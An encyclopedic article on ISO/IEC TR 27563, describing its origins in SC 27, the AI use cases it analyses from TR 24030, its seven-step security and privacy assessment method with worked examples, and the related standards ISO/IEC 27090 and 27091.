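# ISO/IEC TR 27563: a technical report on security and privacy in AI use cases

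## What the report is and how SC 27 came to write it

ISO/IEC TR 27563 is a technical report on how to assess the security and privacy of artificial intelligence (AI) applications. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it on 25 May 2023, according to the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2023). Its full title is *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases — Best practices*. A use case is a structured description of one AI application, including its purpose, stakeholders, data, method and known problems. The report deals mainly with 132 use cases from an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24030. It also covers four that its drafters added, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC TR 27563*, a page on a reference website about security standards.

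ISO and IEC sell the full text. The German publisher VDE Verlag (2023) lists it at 29 pages, and the German standards institute, DIN (2023), charges 182 euros or more. The free preview of ISO/IEC's *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases* (2023) includes the contents list, foreword, introduction and scope. ISO also posts the analysis of the 132 cases as a free attachment.

### The committees and the type of document

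National bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts to the technical committees of ISO and IEC and vote on the experts' drafts. The two organisations share one committee for information technology, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which divides its field among subcommittees. Two of these subcommittees contributed to the material that TR 27563 draws on.

SC 27 writes standards on information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. JTC 1 set it up in 1990, and by August 2026 it had 55 participating member countries and 257 publications, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security in an organisation. In October 2004 JTC 1 closed a one-year study group on privacy technologies and assigned further work on them to SC 27, according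 to a presentation by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 5. Two years later SC 27 created Working Group 5 (WG 5) for identity management and privacy technologies, and WG 5 later wrote TR 27563.

The other subcommittee, SC 42, writes standards on AI and guides other committees that work on AI applications. Many AI standards have security and privacy components, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *SC 27 Business Plan 2022* (2022) gives as the reason for close cooperation between the two subcommittees. ISO lists them as liaison committees with access to each other's documents. For TR 27563, SC 27 took the descriptions of AI applications that SC 42 had collected and examined them for security and privacy.

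A technical report provides information and, unlike an International Standard, contains no requirements. An organisation that claims to conform to an International Standard has to meet any requirements it contains. For example, under the scope of ISO/IEC 27701, SC 27's standard on managing privacy, an organisation that claims conformity cannot leave out any requirement in clause 5. IPEN's *ISO* reproduces this scope on a wiki about privacy standards. Because TR 27563 is a technical report, no auditor can certify an organisation against it, though the organisation can follow it and tell its customers so.

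A technical report also goes through fewer stages than a full International Standard, which usually passes through a committee draft, a draft standard and often a final draft, with national votes along the way. ISO/IEC note in the foreword that the approval criteria vary with the type of document. Publication therefore shows that SC 27's members accepted the text as useful information, which is less demanding than agreeing on rules that others must meet.

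### Security, privacy and the difference between them

Security usually means protecting three properties of information: confidentiality (only people with permission can read it), integrity (nobody can alter it improperly) and availability (people with permission can get it when they need it). SC 27's official scope includes all three, plus accountability, the ability to trace an action to whoever took it.

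Privacy concerns whether information is collected, used and shared in ways that respect the interests of the people it describes. The central term is personally identifiable information (PII), which ISO/IEC define as information that someone can use to establish a link to the natural person it relates to, or that "is or can be directly or indirectly linked to a natural person". A natural person is a human being rather than a company. A note to the definition says that deciding whether a person is identifiable should take into account every means that could reasonably be used by the holder of the data "or by any other party" to make the link. A file with the names deleted may therefore still contain PII if another organisation holds a second file that allows the records to be matched to people.

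A system can be secure and still harm privacy. Suppose an employer encrypts its staff's messages, restricts access to them and keeps reliable backups. It then trains a model on the messages to predict which employees are depressed, and shows the results to managers who have permission to see them. No intruder has got in, and nobody has altered or lost a record, but the managers now have guesses about the mental health of employees who never disclosed it. In a page on a later SC 27 draft, IsecT identifies inferring sensitive details as one way AI can erode privacy, along with linking information from separate sources back to individuals.

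Security can also fail without a breach of privacy, as when an attacker corrupts the model that controls a factory's machines. The failure may be serious, but it involves no personal data. TR 27563 treats security and privacy separately because "the analysis of security and the analysis of privacy can differ".

### From a study of privacy to a report on both

The work that led to TR 27563 at first covered only privacy. In October 2018 WG 5 opened a twelve-month study period titled "Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Privacy". A study period is an exploratory stage in which experts examine whether a new standard or report is needed. According to IPEN's *Completed study periods and pwis*, this one was to review the emerging field of AI and assess its potential impact on privacy. Seven people led it: Antonio Kung, Srinivas Poosarla, Peter Dickman, Gurshabad Grover, Peter Deussen, Heung Youl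 Youm and Zhao Yunwei.

Kung, whose name comes first in every list of leaders, runs the Paris engineering firm Trialog and had already edited WG 5's documents on privacy engineering and on privacy in smart cities. (Trialog's web domain also hosts the IPEN wiki, the fullest public account of these years, so the account comes from close to the project. SC 27's own documents confirm its later stages.) In January 2019, three months into the study, Kung gave a talk from "a security and privacy viewpoint", *The impact of AI on lifecycle processes* (Kung, 2019). The slides plot risks by likelihood and impact, then describe how AI could raise or lower them. Defenders could use AI to make attacks less likely or less damaging, while attackers could use it to find vulnerabilities or prepare attacks faster. The talk also covered attacks on AI systems themselves, such as altering a stop sign so that a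 driverless car misreads it, or poisoning a model's training data. Kung ended by asking what a security and privacy governance model for AI should look like.

WG 5 heard interim reports in Tel Aviv in April 2019 and in Paris that October, when the original twelve months ran out. It then extended the study by six months and added two tasks. One was to study the AI use cases that SC 42 was gathering for TR 24030, which ISO and IEC published in 2021. The other was to check how AI affected ISO/IEC 27701, the privacy management standard published in August 2019. Two leaders of the study, Poosarla and Youm, were among that standard's editors. WG 5 received the results of both tasks in April 2020.

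The use cases mattered more for what followed because they gave the group a fixed set of applications to examine, rather than AI as a whole. A second six-month extension added security. IPEN gives no reason for the addition, though it suited a subcommittee responsible for both security and privacy, and many privacy harms start with a security failure. The fourth and last report, in September 2020, included a contribution on security and privacy in eHealth for ISO's committee on health informatics.

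By then the pandemic had moved all of SC 27's meetings online. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *SC 27 Business Plan 2020* (2020), WG 5 complained that virtual meetings got the formal steps done but "deeper exchanges don't really happen", especially among experts who had never met in person. It thought the loss was worst in interdisciplinary fields and for new approaches, a description that fits the AI work well. WG 5 listed nothing on AI among the publications it expected over the following year.

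In September 2020 WG 5 turned the study into a preliminary work item, PWI 6089, "Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Security and Privacy". A preliminary work item is still exploratory, but it has a number and a place in the work programme. The seven leaders stayed on for its first phase and Volker Smoljko joined them. Their brief was to investigate whether to propose one or several documents, and after reports in April and October 2021 the work had split into three parts:

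- The study of the use cases became a project for a technical report, the future TR 27563. (IPEN's page on the study periods misprints the number as 27653.)
- Guidance on privacy stayed in PWI 6089 as its second phase, under Kung and Lenora Zimmerman, and led to the proposal for ISO/IEC 27091.
- Guidance on security threats moved to a separate item, PWI 7699, in WG 4, the SC 27 group for security controls and services. It became ISO/IEC 27090.

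Of the three, only the use-case report kept security and privacy in one document. IPEN lists the report's project leaders as Kung, Dickman, Youm, Zhao, Smoljko, Poosarla and Kelvin Magtalas. Magtalas was new to the group, and Grover and Deussen are no longer listed.

### The change of title

The title changed twice before publication. In March 2022, SC 27's business plan listed the draft as "Impact of security and privacy in artificial intelligence"; IPEN gives a version of this title that ends in "AI use cases". ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Overview of SC 27 Structure, Members and Work Programme* (2022), which gives the position on 19 May 2022, lists it without "Impact of", as "Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases". "Best practices" was added some time in the year before publication.

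The description of the contents also changed. IPEN's page still lists the objective as informing readers "how to assess the impact of security and privacy in AI use cases". In May 2022 SC 27 said only that the report would give information on security and privacy in the use cases. The published scope covers best practices for assessing security and privacy in them.

The report's first title, "Impact of security and privacy in artificial intelligence", was awkward. PWI 6089 was about the impact of AI on security and privacy, but the title reversed this, as though security and privacy were acting on AI. It also implied that the report would contain findings about effects, and written descriptions of applications are weak evidence for those. They can show that a system handles medical records, for example, but seldom what happened to the patients. "Impact" also has a settled meaning in this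 field. A privacy impact assessment is a formal exercise with its own SC 27 standard, ISO/IEC 29134, and readers could easily have mistaken the new report for an AI version of that standard.

"Best practices" ordinarily suggests that somebody has compared several ways of doing a thing and found which works best. The contents list has an analysis of the use cases, templates, supporting information and an annex of further cases, but no clause heading mentions a comparison or trial of methods. Here the phrase probably has the looser meaning of advice that a group of experts could agree on. The scope also limits the practices to *assessing* security and privacy, so a developer is more likely to find a method for working out which safeguards a given system needs than a catalogue of proven safeguards. The plain title of May 2022 described the contents more exactly than either of the others.

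### The motives in the introduction

ISO/IEC TR 27563 opens with the spread of AI and machine learning in the digital industry. Algorithms now make decisions that can damage people's privacy, and in some cases harm them, unless adequate safeguards are in place. Which safeguards are adequate depends on the type of process, the sensitivity of the data and the likely harm. This is the practical reason for working from use cases, since a safeguard that suits one application may be excessive or useless in another.

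The introduction then cites three groups that had voiced the same concern. Practitioners had agreed on 23 principles for AI at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017, covering research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Standards developers had produced a report on "ethically aligned design" through an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. Among policy makers, the European Commission had appointed a high-level expert group on AI, which later published an assessment list, a set of questions that organisations can use to check their own systems.

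All three are broad statements about the ethics and trustworthiness of AI, and none is mainly about security. The introduction likewise opens only with damage to privacy and safeguards "to protect privacy", and mentions security further down, when describing the document itself. That fits a project that spent its first year and a half on privacy. The reasons for examining security as well are the later widening of the study and SC 27's general remit, and the introduction gives no separate argument for it.

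The report relies on ISO/IEC TR 24028 for its general vocabulary. That report treats security and privacy as properties of a trustworthy AI system, along with reliability, accuracy and safety. The report relies on TR 24030 for the applications, and ISO/IEC advise readers to use the two documents in parallel.

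## The AI use cases and what the survey of them found

The 132 use cases that SC 27 examined come from SC 42's technical report ISO/IEC TR 24030, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2021). Experts submitted the cases between July 2018 and the end of November 2019. The report includes a summary of each one, and ISO posts the original submissions online. ISO says it does not endorse the descriptions, because AI applications vary widely in maturity and success.

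### How SC 42 collected the cases

An SC 42 working group on use cases and applications, with a convenor from Japan, collected the use cases. It wanted to show where AI standards apply and to find needs that new standards could meet. The group first listed application domains, its term for the fields in which people use AI. It then asked experts to describe use cases from those domains on a common template.

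ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2019), a working draft from December 2019, names 24 domains but received no cases for construction, defence, knowledge management or low-resource communities. The contributors came from Austria, Canada, China, Germany, India, Ireland, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and two other JTC 1 subcommittees sent cases. The United States is not on the list, although the American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat.

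Contributors could work from peer-reviewed papers, patents, reports by well-known experts or good white papers from companies. The group also suggested that they choose systems that varied in autonomy and transparency.

Healthcare has the most cases in the published report, with 29, followed by manufacturing with 22. Together they make up 39 percent of the collection. Information and communication technology has ten cases, education and transportation have seven each, and energy has one. Nine cases fit none of the domains.

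The 2019 draft also lists 51 of the 132 systems as in operation, 38 as prototypes and 43 as proofs of concept, which are trials to find out whether an idea works. About three in five had not reached normal use, so their contributors could foresee attacks or leaks but had little experience of them to report.

Where a system runs also affects its security. A hospital that uses a cloud service has to trust the provider with its data, but if it keeps the system in its own building, it has to defend the machines itself. The template had a "deployment model" field for this. The draft lists 47 systems as running on an organisation's own premises and 31 as cloud services. Most of the others run inside a device or vehicle, or combine several arrangements.

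### What the template asked about security and privacy

Three fields in the 2019 template bear directly on security and privacy:

- **Stakeholders** are the people and organisations that can affect the system or feel its effects. The instructions include customers, third parties and the wider community, and also "bad actors".
- **Stakeholders' assets and values** are the things that the system could put at risk. Privacy is one of the examples, alongside safety, reputation and fair treatment.
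- **Threats and vulnerabilities** are the ways in which those assets could come to harm. The examples include new security threats, bias, misuse of the system and "new privacy threats (hidden patterns)". The last of these presumably means personal details that an algorithm can infer from data that seem harmless.

A contributor who completed all three would have started a risk analysis, but the template did not cover how likely each threat was or what the operator had done about it.

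It also had no separate field for the characteristics of the data or for trustworthiness. Both fields are in the second edition of TR 24030, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), whose foreword lists an improved submission form among the main changes. They were probably added in that revision, since the 2019 draft already contained all 132 cases. The missing data field is a serious gap for privacy assessment, because an analyst needs to know whose data a system uses, where they came from and how sensitive they are. The analyst would have had to look for this in the narrative or under "challenges and issues".

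Many contributors also left out information that the template did request. ISO/IEC's 2019 draft reviews the collection and reports that few cases identify their stakeholders and few describe any concern for society. It also says that the submissions do not present data and privacy issues and generally overlook vulnerable users, that the later ones are less complete than the earlier ones, and that a few are not applications of an AI system.

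The wording of some cases improved before publication. The draft title of case 2 was "Revolutionizing Clinical Decision-making using Artificial Intelligence". The published title, "Improve clinical decision-making and risk assessment in mental healthcare", makes it clear that the case involves mental health data, which is some of the most sensitive data a hospital holds.

### Four contrasting cases

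SC 42 examined one case in depth, a system that helps electricity companies decide when to service their transformers (case 51). ISO/IEC's draft compares the system with two other methods. The manufacturer's fixed schedule depends only on how many hours a transformer has run, while a human expert would also consider critical operating measurements. The AI system adds temperature, vibration and noise data from many transformers and feeds everything into a neural network, a type of model that learns patterns from examples. It produces a better maintenance schedule, but engineers can only partly explain it, and a mistake could contribute to a grid failure.

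None of these inputs describes a person, so the case raises little privacy concern. It does raise a security concern, because an attacker who falsified the sensor readings could hide a fault until the transformer broke down. The issues that SC 42 drew from the case for future standards were mostly about data quality, training, explainability and safe operation, and did not include protection against attack. A review by security specialists could correct this kind of omission.

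RAVE (case 55) combines a robot with an on-screen virtual human to expose babies of six to twelve months, including deaf babies, to visual language. One of its challenges is to work out a baby's attention level and cognitive state, which means collecting intimate information about children who cannot consent, in a system that responds to them. The entry lists "None identified" under "societal concerns", but a privacy analyst would be unlikely to agree.

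In Case 56, a system searches pictures posted online for company logos. It can also read the accompanying text to judge whether the person who posted it likes the product. The main technical difficulties are poor lighting, slang and irony. The contributor raised the ethical concern that some cultures might object to automated analysis of public posts. People wrote these posts for others to read, but probably not for a company to study, so the privacy issue is a change of purpose rather than unauthorized access.

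A digital marketing system (case 53) uses a model of a customer's preferences to predict which services the customer will want. The contributor listed collecting, using and protecting user information within the law as a challenge. But the entry for societal concerns lists only benefits: cheaper and better service for users, higher profits for merchants and economic growth for cities. An analyst who read only that entry would miss the privacy issue.

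Other entries include a system that detects fraud by groups of people acting together (case 20), a cloud service that examines chest scans for early lung cancer (case 105) and a trial system that classifies defects on product surfaces (case 33). A leak from the lung cancer service could expose patients' diagnoses. For the defect classifier, the greater risk is probably that a rival or saboteur tampers with the inspection so that faulty goods pass.

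### The findings in clause 5

Clause 5 of TR 27563 contains SC 27's survey of the collection. According to the contents list in ISO/IEC's preview, the clause covers application domains and security from page 3 and privacy from page 4. The templates for assessing other cases begin on page 5, so the survey is very short. IsecT describes it as a systematic analysis of related groups of use cases, with bar charts summarising the results and tables giving more detail.

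Neither the preview nor IsecT's summary gives the figures in the charts. The case-by-case detail is in the free attachment, which IPEN links to as "Security-privacy-AI-use-cases". The original submissions are also free, so a reader can compare SC 27's judgement of a case with what its contributor wrote. That comparison is more useful than quoting the survey's totals, which depend heavily on which cases the experts happened to send.

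The overall share of cases with privacy concerns depends on how many cases come from each domain. Suppose privacy is a concern in nine out of ten healthcare cases but only one in ten manufacturing cases. The collection has 29 healthcare and 22 manufacturing cases, so privacy would be a concern in just over 55 percent of the two groups combined. If experts had instead sent 22 healthcare and 29 manufacturing cases, the share would fall to just under 45 percent, even though nothing about AI in hospitals or factories had changed. Reporting results by domain avoids this problem, but one or two cases provide almost no information about an industry as a whole.

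### The collection as evidence

TR 24030 calls its use cases "representative", and they cover a wide range of applications, but they are not a statistically representative sample. Experts volunteered them, so the collection reflects who took part and what they were willing to make public. Companies have more reason to describe a successful product than to publish its weaknesses. The gap in defence is a particular problem for a study of security, since military systems face some of the most capable attackers.

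The empty fields are also hard to interpret. When a contributor names no threat, either the system faces none or the contributor may not have considered the question. SC 27's analysts could fill such gaps from their own knowledge, as a privacy specialist could easily do for RAVE, but their conclusions would then rest partly on what similar systems usually do, and this system might be different.

The analysts worked independently of the people who had submitted the cases, and their findings do not necessarily reflect the contributors' views, as ISO/IEC note in the introduction to the 2024 edition. This independence is useful because a developer may play down the risks of its own system. But the analysts may also have missed facts that a developer could have told them. A short written description may not mention, for instance, that the developer deleted its recordings after a day or that its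 model never left the building.

The survey can therefore show what kinds of security and privacy problems AI applications raise, with concrete examples of each, but not how common those problems are among AI systems in general. It also cannot show how often they led to harm, particularly since most of the systems were still trials or prototypes.

### The two editions of TR 24030

SC 42 kept collecting use cases after the first edition and had 187 submissions by the end of June 2022. It then selected 81 systems in operation for the second edition, which replaced the first in April 2024. SC 27's analysis covers only the use cases in the first edition, from 2021.

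| | 2021 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions received | 132 | 187 |
| Cases included | 132 | 81 |
| Domains with cases | 20, plus "others" | 18 |
| Healthcare cases | 29 | 20 |
| Manufacturing cases | 22 | 10 |
| Cases that SC 27 analysed | 132 | 51 |

The current edition includes only 51 of the original 132 cases, or 39 percent. Its other 30 cases are new, so TR 27563 does not analyze 37 percent of the collection it is meant to accompany.

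The selection closely follows the status recorded in 2019. It keeps 50 of the 51 cases that the draft listed as in operation, and replaces "Application of Strong Artificial Intelligence" (case 111) with "Water crystal mapping" (case 77), which was a prototype in 2019. The label "in operation" may not be reliable for every case, because one of the new healthcare cases is titled "Symptom assessment (hypothetical)".

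Dropping the trials removed some of the cases where security matters most for physical safety. All five self-driving vehicle and train cases are gone, including a convoy of vehicles on public roads and an unstaffed vehicle that protects road works. The transformer system, RAVE and the logo detector are also gone, but the digital marketing system remains.

Several of the new cases have titles that raise privacy questions. One detects pickpockets in a crowd and involves "training with privacy-sensitive data". Others concern video surveillance, business use of connected devices for surveillance, and AI services for health insurance companies. The survey in TR 27563 has no entry for any of these cases, so an organisation planning a similar system could not use them as worked examples.

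The old analysis is still useful for the 51 surviving cases, which a reader can trace because SC 42 kept their numbers. Many have new titles without the product name. For example, the VTrain recommendation engine is now "A recommendation system for industrial training" (case 23). SC 42 also restructured the descriptions, and the new fields for data and trustworthiness may contain information that SC 27's analysts did not have.

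The 2024 edition of TR 24030 refers readers to TR 27563 for security and privacy and states that the analysis there concerns the 2021 cases. TR 27563 specifies the 2021 edition in the headings of clause 5, but its introduction advises reading TR 24030 in parallel without giving a year. Someone who follows that advice today and buys the current edition will find summaries of fewer than half the cases in the survey. The original submissions to the first edition are more useful to read alongside TR 27563.

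The gap may soon widen, because TR 24030 reached the stage "to be revised" in 2025, only a year after its second edition appeared. A third edition could drop more of the 2021 cases, and any cases it added would need a new analysis.

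## How the report assesses a use case

Clause 6 of TR 27563 contains about one page of templates for analysing a use case. Clause 7, "Supporting information", is twelve pages long and has seven headings, each an instruction to the analyst, such as "Describe ecosystem". The free preview ends before clause 7, so this section takes the order of the steps from ISO/IEC's contents list and bases its explanations on how security and privacy specialists normally use the terms.

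### The seven steps

Norma (case 118 in SC 42's collection) illustrates most of the steps. It is a prototype system for factories and repair shops. Engineers wear augmented-reality glasses that show them how to assemble or repair a product. The system films the work, warns the engineer about mistakes, records every step and reports violations to the quality control department.

The analyst first describes the ecosystem, meaning the people and organisations that supply, run or use the system or are affected by it, and the data that pass between them. For Norma, the list would include the factory, its engineers, the quality control department, the supplier of the glasses and the customers who buy the products. The analyst would also note who can see the video. Kung had worked with this idea before. IPEN describes ISO/IEC TS 27570, the smart-city guidelines that Kung co-edited, as the first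 ecosystem-oriented standard for privacy. ISO's *Privacy by design for consumer goods and services* (2023), a collection of use cases drafted by a group under Kung, also has a section called "Ecosystem viewpoint". The approach suits AI because one company may collect the data, another train the model and a third use it, and each sees only part of the risk.

The analyst next assesses the systems of interest, which are the AI systems within the ecosystem that they have chosen to examine. Nobody has identified a concern or risk yet, so this assessment is probably a first judgement of how much security and privacy matter. The analyst records that judgement and the boundary of each system.

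The boundary of the system of interest can change the result. Case 117 describes a service that helps doctors choose drugs. Its databases contain only official drug instructions and clinical recommendations, so an analyst who examined them alone would find no PII. But a doctor who uses the service compares this information with a "portrait" of the patient, which can include laboratory results, genetic factors and eating habits. If the system of interest includes the doctor's query, privacy becomes a central issue.

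The third step is to identify concerns. A concern is a security or privacy property that matters to someone with a stake in the system, such as the confidentiality of Norma's video, which could show a competitor how the factory makes its products. The analyst records the property and who cares about it, but does not yet ask how it could be compromised.

To turn a concern into a risk, the analyst adds a harmful event, its likelihood and its consequences. Norma's contributor supplied the event, which is that the video could leak. An analyst would add who might leak it, how likely that is and who would suffer. A security loss usually falls on the organisation, but a privacy risk can be serious for individuals even if the organisation loses nothing. ISO/IEC 27557, co-edited by TR 27563 project leader Kelvin Magtalas, advises organisations to include the effects on individuals when they manage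 their own privacy risks.

Controls are technical or organisational measures that reduce the risks. Norma's contributor proposed one, installing the system on the company's internal network. The analyst matches each control to a risk and notes how much risk remains. This step takes up about four pages of TR 27563, more than any other. SC 27 also has standards on controls, including ISO/IEC 29151 on protecting PII in general and others on deleting data and asking for consent online.

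Assurance is the reason to believe that a control is in place and works. Norma's contributor says the company's security policy ensures the safety of all the material. But a policy only tells employees what to do, and somebody may have connected the internal network to the internet anyway. A test in which a hired attacker tries to reach the video from outside would be better evidence. The heading for this step refers to assurance "concerns", so the analyst probably records who needs to be confident about which control, and what evidence would satisfy them. For example, a factory manager might accept an internal check, while a customer would want an independent one.

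The last step is to identify what a security or privacy plan must contain. Based on the findings, the plan specifies who installs each control and by when, who checks it, and what staff do if it fails. For an AI system, it should also specify which changes require a new assessment, since retraining a model on new data can alter its behaviour. ISO/IEC TR 27563 calls these contents "requirements", but the analyst sets them for the organisation's own plan, because a technical report cannot impose requirements.

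### Why security and privacy need separate assessments

The two assessments often support the same control. If the factory deletes Norma's video after a week, a thief will find less to steal and managers will have less footage of each engineer.

Detailed logging can improve security while reducing privacy. A security team wants a full record of who did what and when, to detect an intruder or trace a fault. In Norma, the same record could show how fast each engineer works, how many mistakes they make and when they take breaks. The contributor listed a leak of the video as a threat, but not the filming of the staff.

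An analyst who considered only security might recommend keeping the recordings for longer. An analyst assessing privacy separately would ask who may watch the recordings, when to delete them, and whether the factory needs to know which engineer appears in them. A combined score could hide this conflict, because the benefit to security and the harm to privacy might cancel each other out.

### Pairing threats with properties

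One way to turn concerns into risks is to pair each property with the threat that would damage it. SC 27's experts did this in a working draft of ISO/IEC 27091, the guidance on AI and privacy that grew out of the same exploratory project as TR 27563. *Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2024), a presentation for the data storage association SNIA, reproduces the draft's table of privacy threats. Eric Hibbard works for Samsung Semiconductor and co-led an SC 27 study of security and privacy in connected devices in 2017. The table below paraphrases the draft's descriptions.

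| Threat | What happens | Property to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Linkability | Someone can connect two or more actions, identities or pieces of information | Unlinkability |
| Identifiability | Someone can connect an identity with an action or a piece of information | Anonymity |
| Non-repudiation | A person cannot deny an action that others can neither confirm nor contradict | Plausible deniability |
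| Detectability | Someone can detect a person's activities | Undetectability and unobservability |
| Disclosure of information | Someone reveals the content of the data | Confidentiality |
| Unawareness | People do not know what PII about them an organisation is processing | Content awareness |
| Non-compliance | An organisation does not tell people about its privacy policy, or does not let them give consent as the law requires | Policy and consent compliance |

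The initials spell LINDDUN, the name of a method for finding privacy threats that researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed.

Linkability and identifiability are easy to confuse. A shop that recognises the same phone on every visit can link the visits without knowing whose phone it is. If the owner then pays by card, the shop may be able to identify them and attach their name to the earlier visits. Detectability requires even less information. Someone who learns that an addiction clinic has a file on a neighbour has learned something sensitive, even if they can never open the file.

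Of the seven properties, only confidentiality is also one of the three standard properties of information security. A company could therefore keep its data confidential and still expose people to the other six threats. Non-repudiation is a goal in security but a threat in privacy. A bank's security team wants proof that a customer ordered a transfer, but proof of who sent a message could endanger an anonymous whistleblower.

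SC 27's experts have a list for security as well. Hibbard (2024), in *Security and Privacy Concerns for AI*, reproduced six attacks on AI systems from a committee draft of ISO/IEC 27090:

- Poisoning: an attacker inserts malicious data so that the system learns or behaves incorrectly.
- Evasion: an input looks normal to people, but the system classifies it wrongly.
- Membership inference: an attacker works out whether particular data, such as a person's record, were in the training set.
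- Model exfiltration: an attacker copies the model, either directly or by querying it many times.
- Model inversion: carefully chosen inputs make the model produce something close to its original training data.
- Scaling attacks: an attacker overwhelms the system with requests.

The draft's table describes the attacks but does not match them to properties. Van der Veer's slides on the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security, match a similar list of attacks to properties. They classify membership inference and model inversion as threats to the confidentiality of training data. If the training data describe people, both attacks belong in the privacy assessment too.

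### A worked example: "Loan in 7 minutes"

The following analysis of "Loan in 7 minutes" (case 119) is an illustration and does not come from TR 27563. The case is a good example because the system is in operation and its contributor left the threats and vulnerabilities field blank. It is also one of the 51 cases that SC 42 kept in the 2024 edition.

The Russian bank Sberbank offers these loans to medium-sized and large businesses. According to ISO/IEC's 2019 draft, a client completes a short online form, and the system collects the client's transactions from the bank's records and other information from credit bureaus. It then estimates the risk and calculates offers, with no person involved in the decision. The system also examines how companies influence each other. After the client chooses an offer, the system generates the documents, a "Robot Lawyer" checks the client's legal papers,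 and the client signs with an electronic certificate.

#### The security assessment

The ecosystem includes the bank, its clients, the credit bureaus, the authority that verifies the electronic signatures, and potential fraudsters. The system of interest is the lending model, together with the data it receives and the offers it produces. It runs on the bank's premises. Security matters a great deal because the system can commit large sums without anyone there to notice a strange application.

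One concern is integrity, because the bank needs the data behind each decision to give a true picture of the client. The bank could lose the whole loan if a fraudulent company moves money in circles between firms it controls, so that its turnover looks healthy, and then disappears. This fraud is a form of evasion and does not require breaking into the bank's computers.

As controls, the bank could check for circular payments, limit the size of automated loans and have a person review unusual applications. The review would somewhat reduce the speed for which the product is named. For assurance, a test team could submit applications from invented companies and count how many receive an offer. The bank already measures the proportion of lending that clients fail to repay on time, but that figure is available late and includes both fraud and ordinary business failure. The plan would specify who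 runs the test, how often, and how bad the result must be before the bank suspends automated lending.

#### The privacy assessment

The system probably uses PII, though an analyst might conclude otherwise because the clients are companies rather than natural persons. A company's transactions are likely to include salaries and payments to sole traders, and a credit bureau's files may cover the company's owners. The ecosystem therefore includes employees, suppliers and owners, many of whom never applied for a loan. The system of interest has to include the bank's store of transactions as well as the lending model. Privacy matters less here than it would in a hospital, but more than an analyst might expect for business loans.

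One concern is unlinkability. An employee who receives a salary through the bank would not expect the bank to combine the payment with other records to judge a loan application. While looking for connections between companies, the system could link one person's payments across several of them and reveal a second job or a family relationship. The likelihood depends on whether the model receives names, which the contributor did not specify.

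As a control, the bank could replace individual payments with monthly totals before the data reach the model. For assurance, an auditor could search the model's input for the salaries of known employees. The plan would set deletion dates, specify how the bank will inform the people concerned, and require a new assessment whenever the bank adds a data source.

An analyst doing this today could also use ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Privacy guidelines for fintech services*, published a year after TR 27563. The guidelines cover services for businesses and consumers. According to IsecT, one annex lists common vulnerabilities and privacy risks, and another describes how AI in financial services processes PII.

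#### Where the two results conflict

To detect circular payments, the bank has to know who paid whom, but the privacy control removes that information. The bank could run the fraud check separately, with access limited to a few people, and give the lending model only the totals. None of the seven headings mentions resolving such conflicts. The plan is the natural place to do it, provided the same people read both assessments.

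The contributor listed only one value for customers, "fair treatment", and neither assessment covers it well. The model could reject sound businesses from poor regions while keeping every record secure and private. Hibbard lists "highly secure but unfair systems" as one example of undesirable AI. The bank would need to examine fairness separately.

### The additional cases in Annex A

Annex A covers the drafters' four extra use cases on pages 18 to 27, about a third of the document and an average of two and a half pages each. ISO/IEC's contents list, IsecT and IPEN do not name these use cases.

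The drafters could include details about stakeholders and data in these cases that many of SC 42's contributors left out of theirs, which would make them better models for an analyst to copy. They are weaker evidence that the method works, because people who write both a case and its analysis can make the two fit. Applying the templates to a system that somebody else had described badly would be a harder test.

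### What the analyst has to decide

The seven steps set out what an analyst should look for, but much of the result depends on judgement. In the loan example, the analyst had to decide that employees belonged in the ecosystem, that fraud was likely and that a test with invented companies would be enough evidence. Another analyst could reasonably disagree with all three decisions.

A scoring rule would make some of these judgements easier to compare. For example, a bank could rate likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, multiply them and act on any risk that scores above 10. If one analyst gives the circular-payment fraud a likelihood of 2 and consequences of 4, it scores 8 and the bank does nothing. If a colleague rates the likelihood at 3, it scores 12 and the bank pays for a control. The analysts would still disagree, but they could see that they disagree about likelihood.

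The public descriptions of TR 27563 by ISO/IEC, IPEN and IsecT mention no scoring rule and no threshold for acceptable risk. SC 27's analysts must have sorted the cases into categories to draw the survey's bar charts, so the full text or the free attachment may give some criteria.

The same descriptions do not mention any test of whether two analysts would reach the same result. Such a test would have to allow for chance. If two analysts each picked 90 out of 100 cases at random as raising privacy concerns, they would still agree on about 82, because both would say yes in about 81 and no in about one. Agreement on 86 cases would be four better than chance, out of a possible 18. This ratio, called Cohen's kappa, is about 0.22 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A second team could run such a test by independently assessing a sample of the 132 cases and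 comparing its results with SC 27's.

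## What the report led to and how it has been received

TR 27563 was the first document to come out of PWI 6089, WG 5's exploratory project on AI. The project's work on privacy led to ISO/IEC 27091, and its work on security threats led to ISO/IEC 27090. Both took more than three years longer than TR 27563.

### ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy

WG 5 kept the privacy work. According to IPEN, it began preparing a proposal for a standard after a meeting in March 2022, and the proposal went to a ballot after the October meeting. The project started in February 2023, three months before TR 27563 came out. Antonio Kung, the first-named leader of TR 27563, is one of the project's three editors, with Lenora Zimmerman and Byoung-Moon Chin.

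WG 5 first planned guidance on how AI affects "individual privacy and society at-large", including how social and regulatory expectations influence organisations' use of AI. The scope in ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* (2026) is narrower. It covers identifying privacy risks throughout an AI system's life cycle, evaluating their consequences and treating them, but does not mention society.

ISO lists the draft at 31 pages, two more than TR 27563. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091*, the draft has an overview of privacy risk management and two clauses, one on attacks that expose personal data and another on building privacy into each stage of a system's life. It also discusses how AI can help protect privacy, for instance by managing consent or detecting violations.

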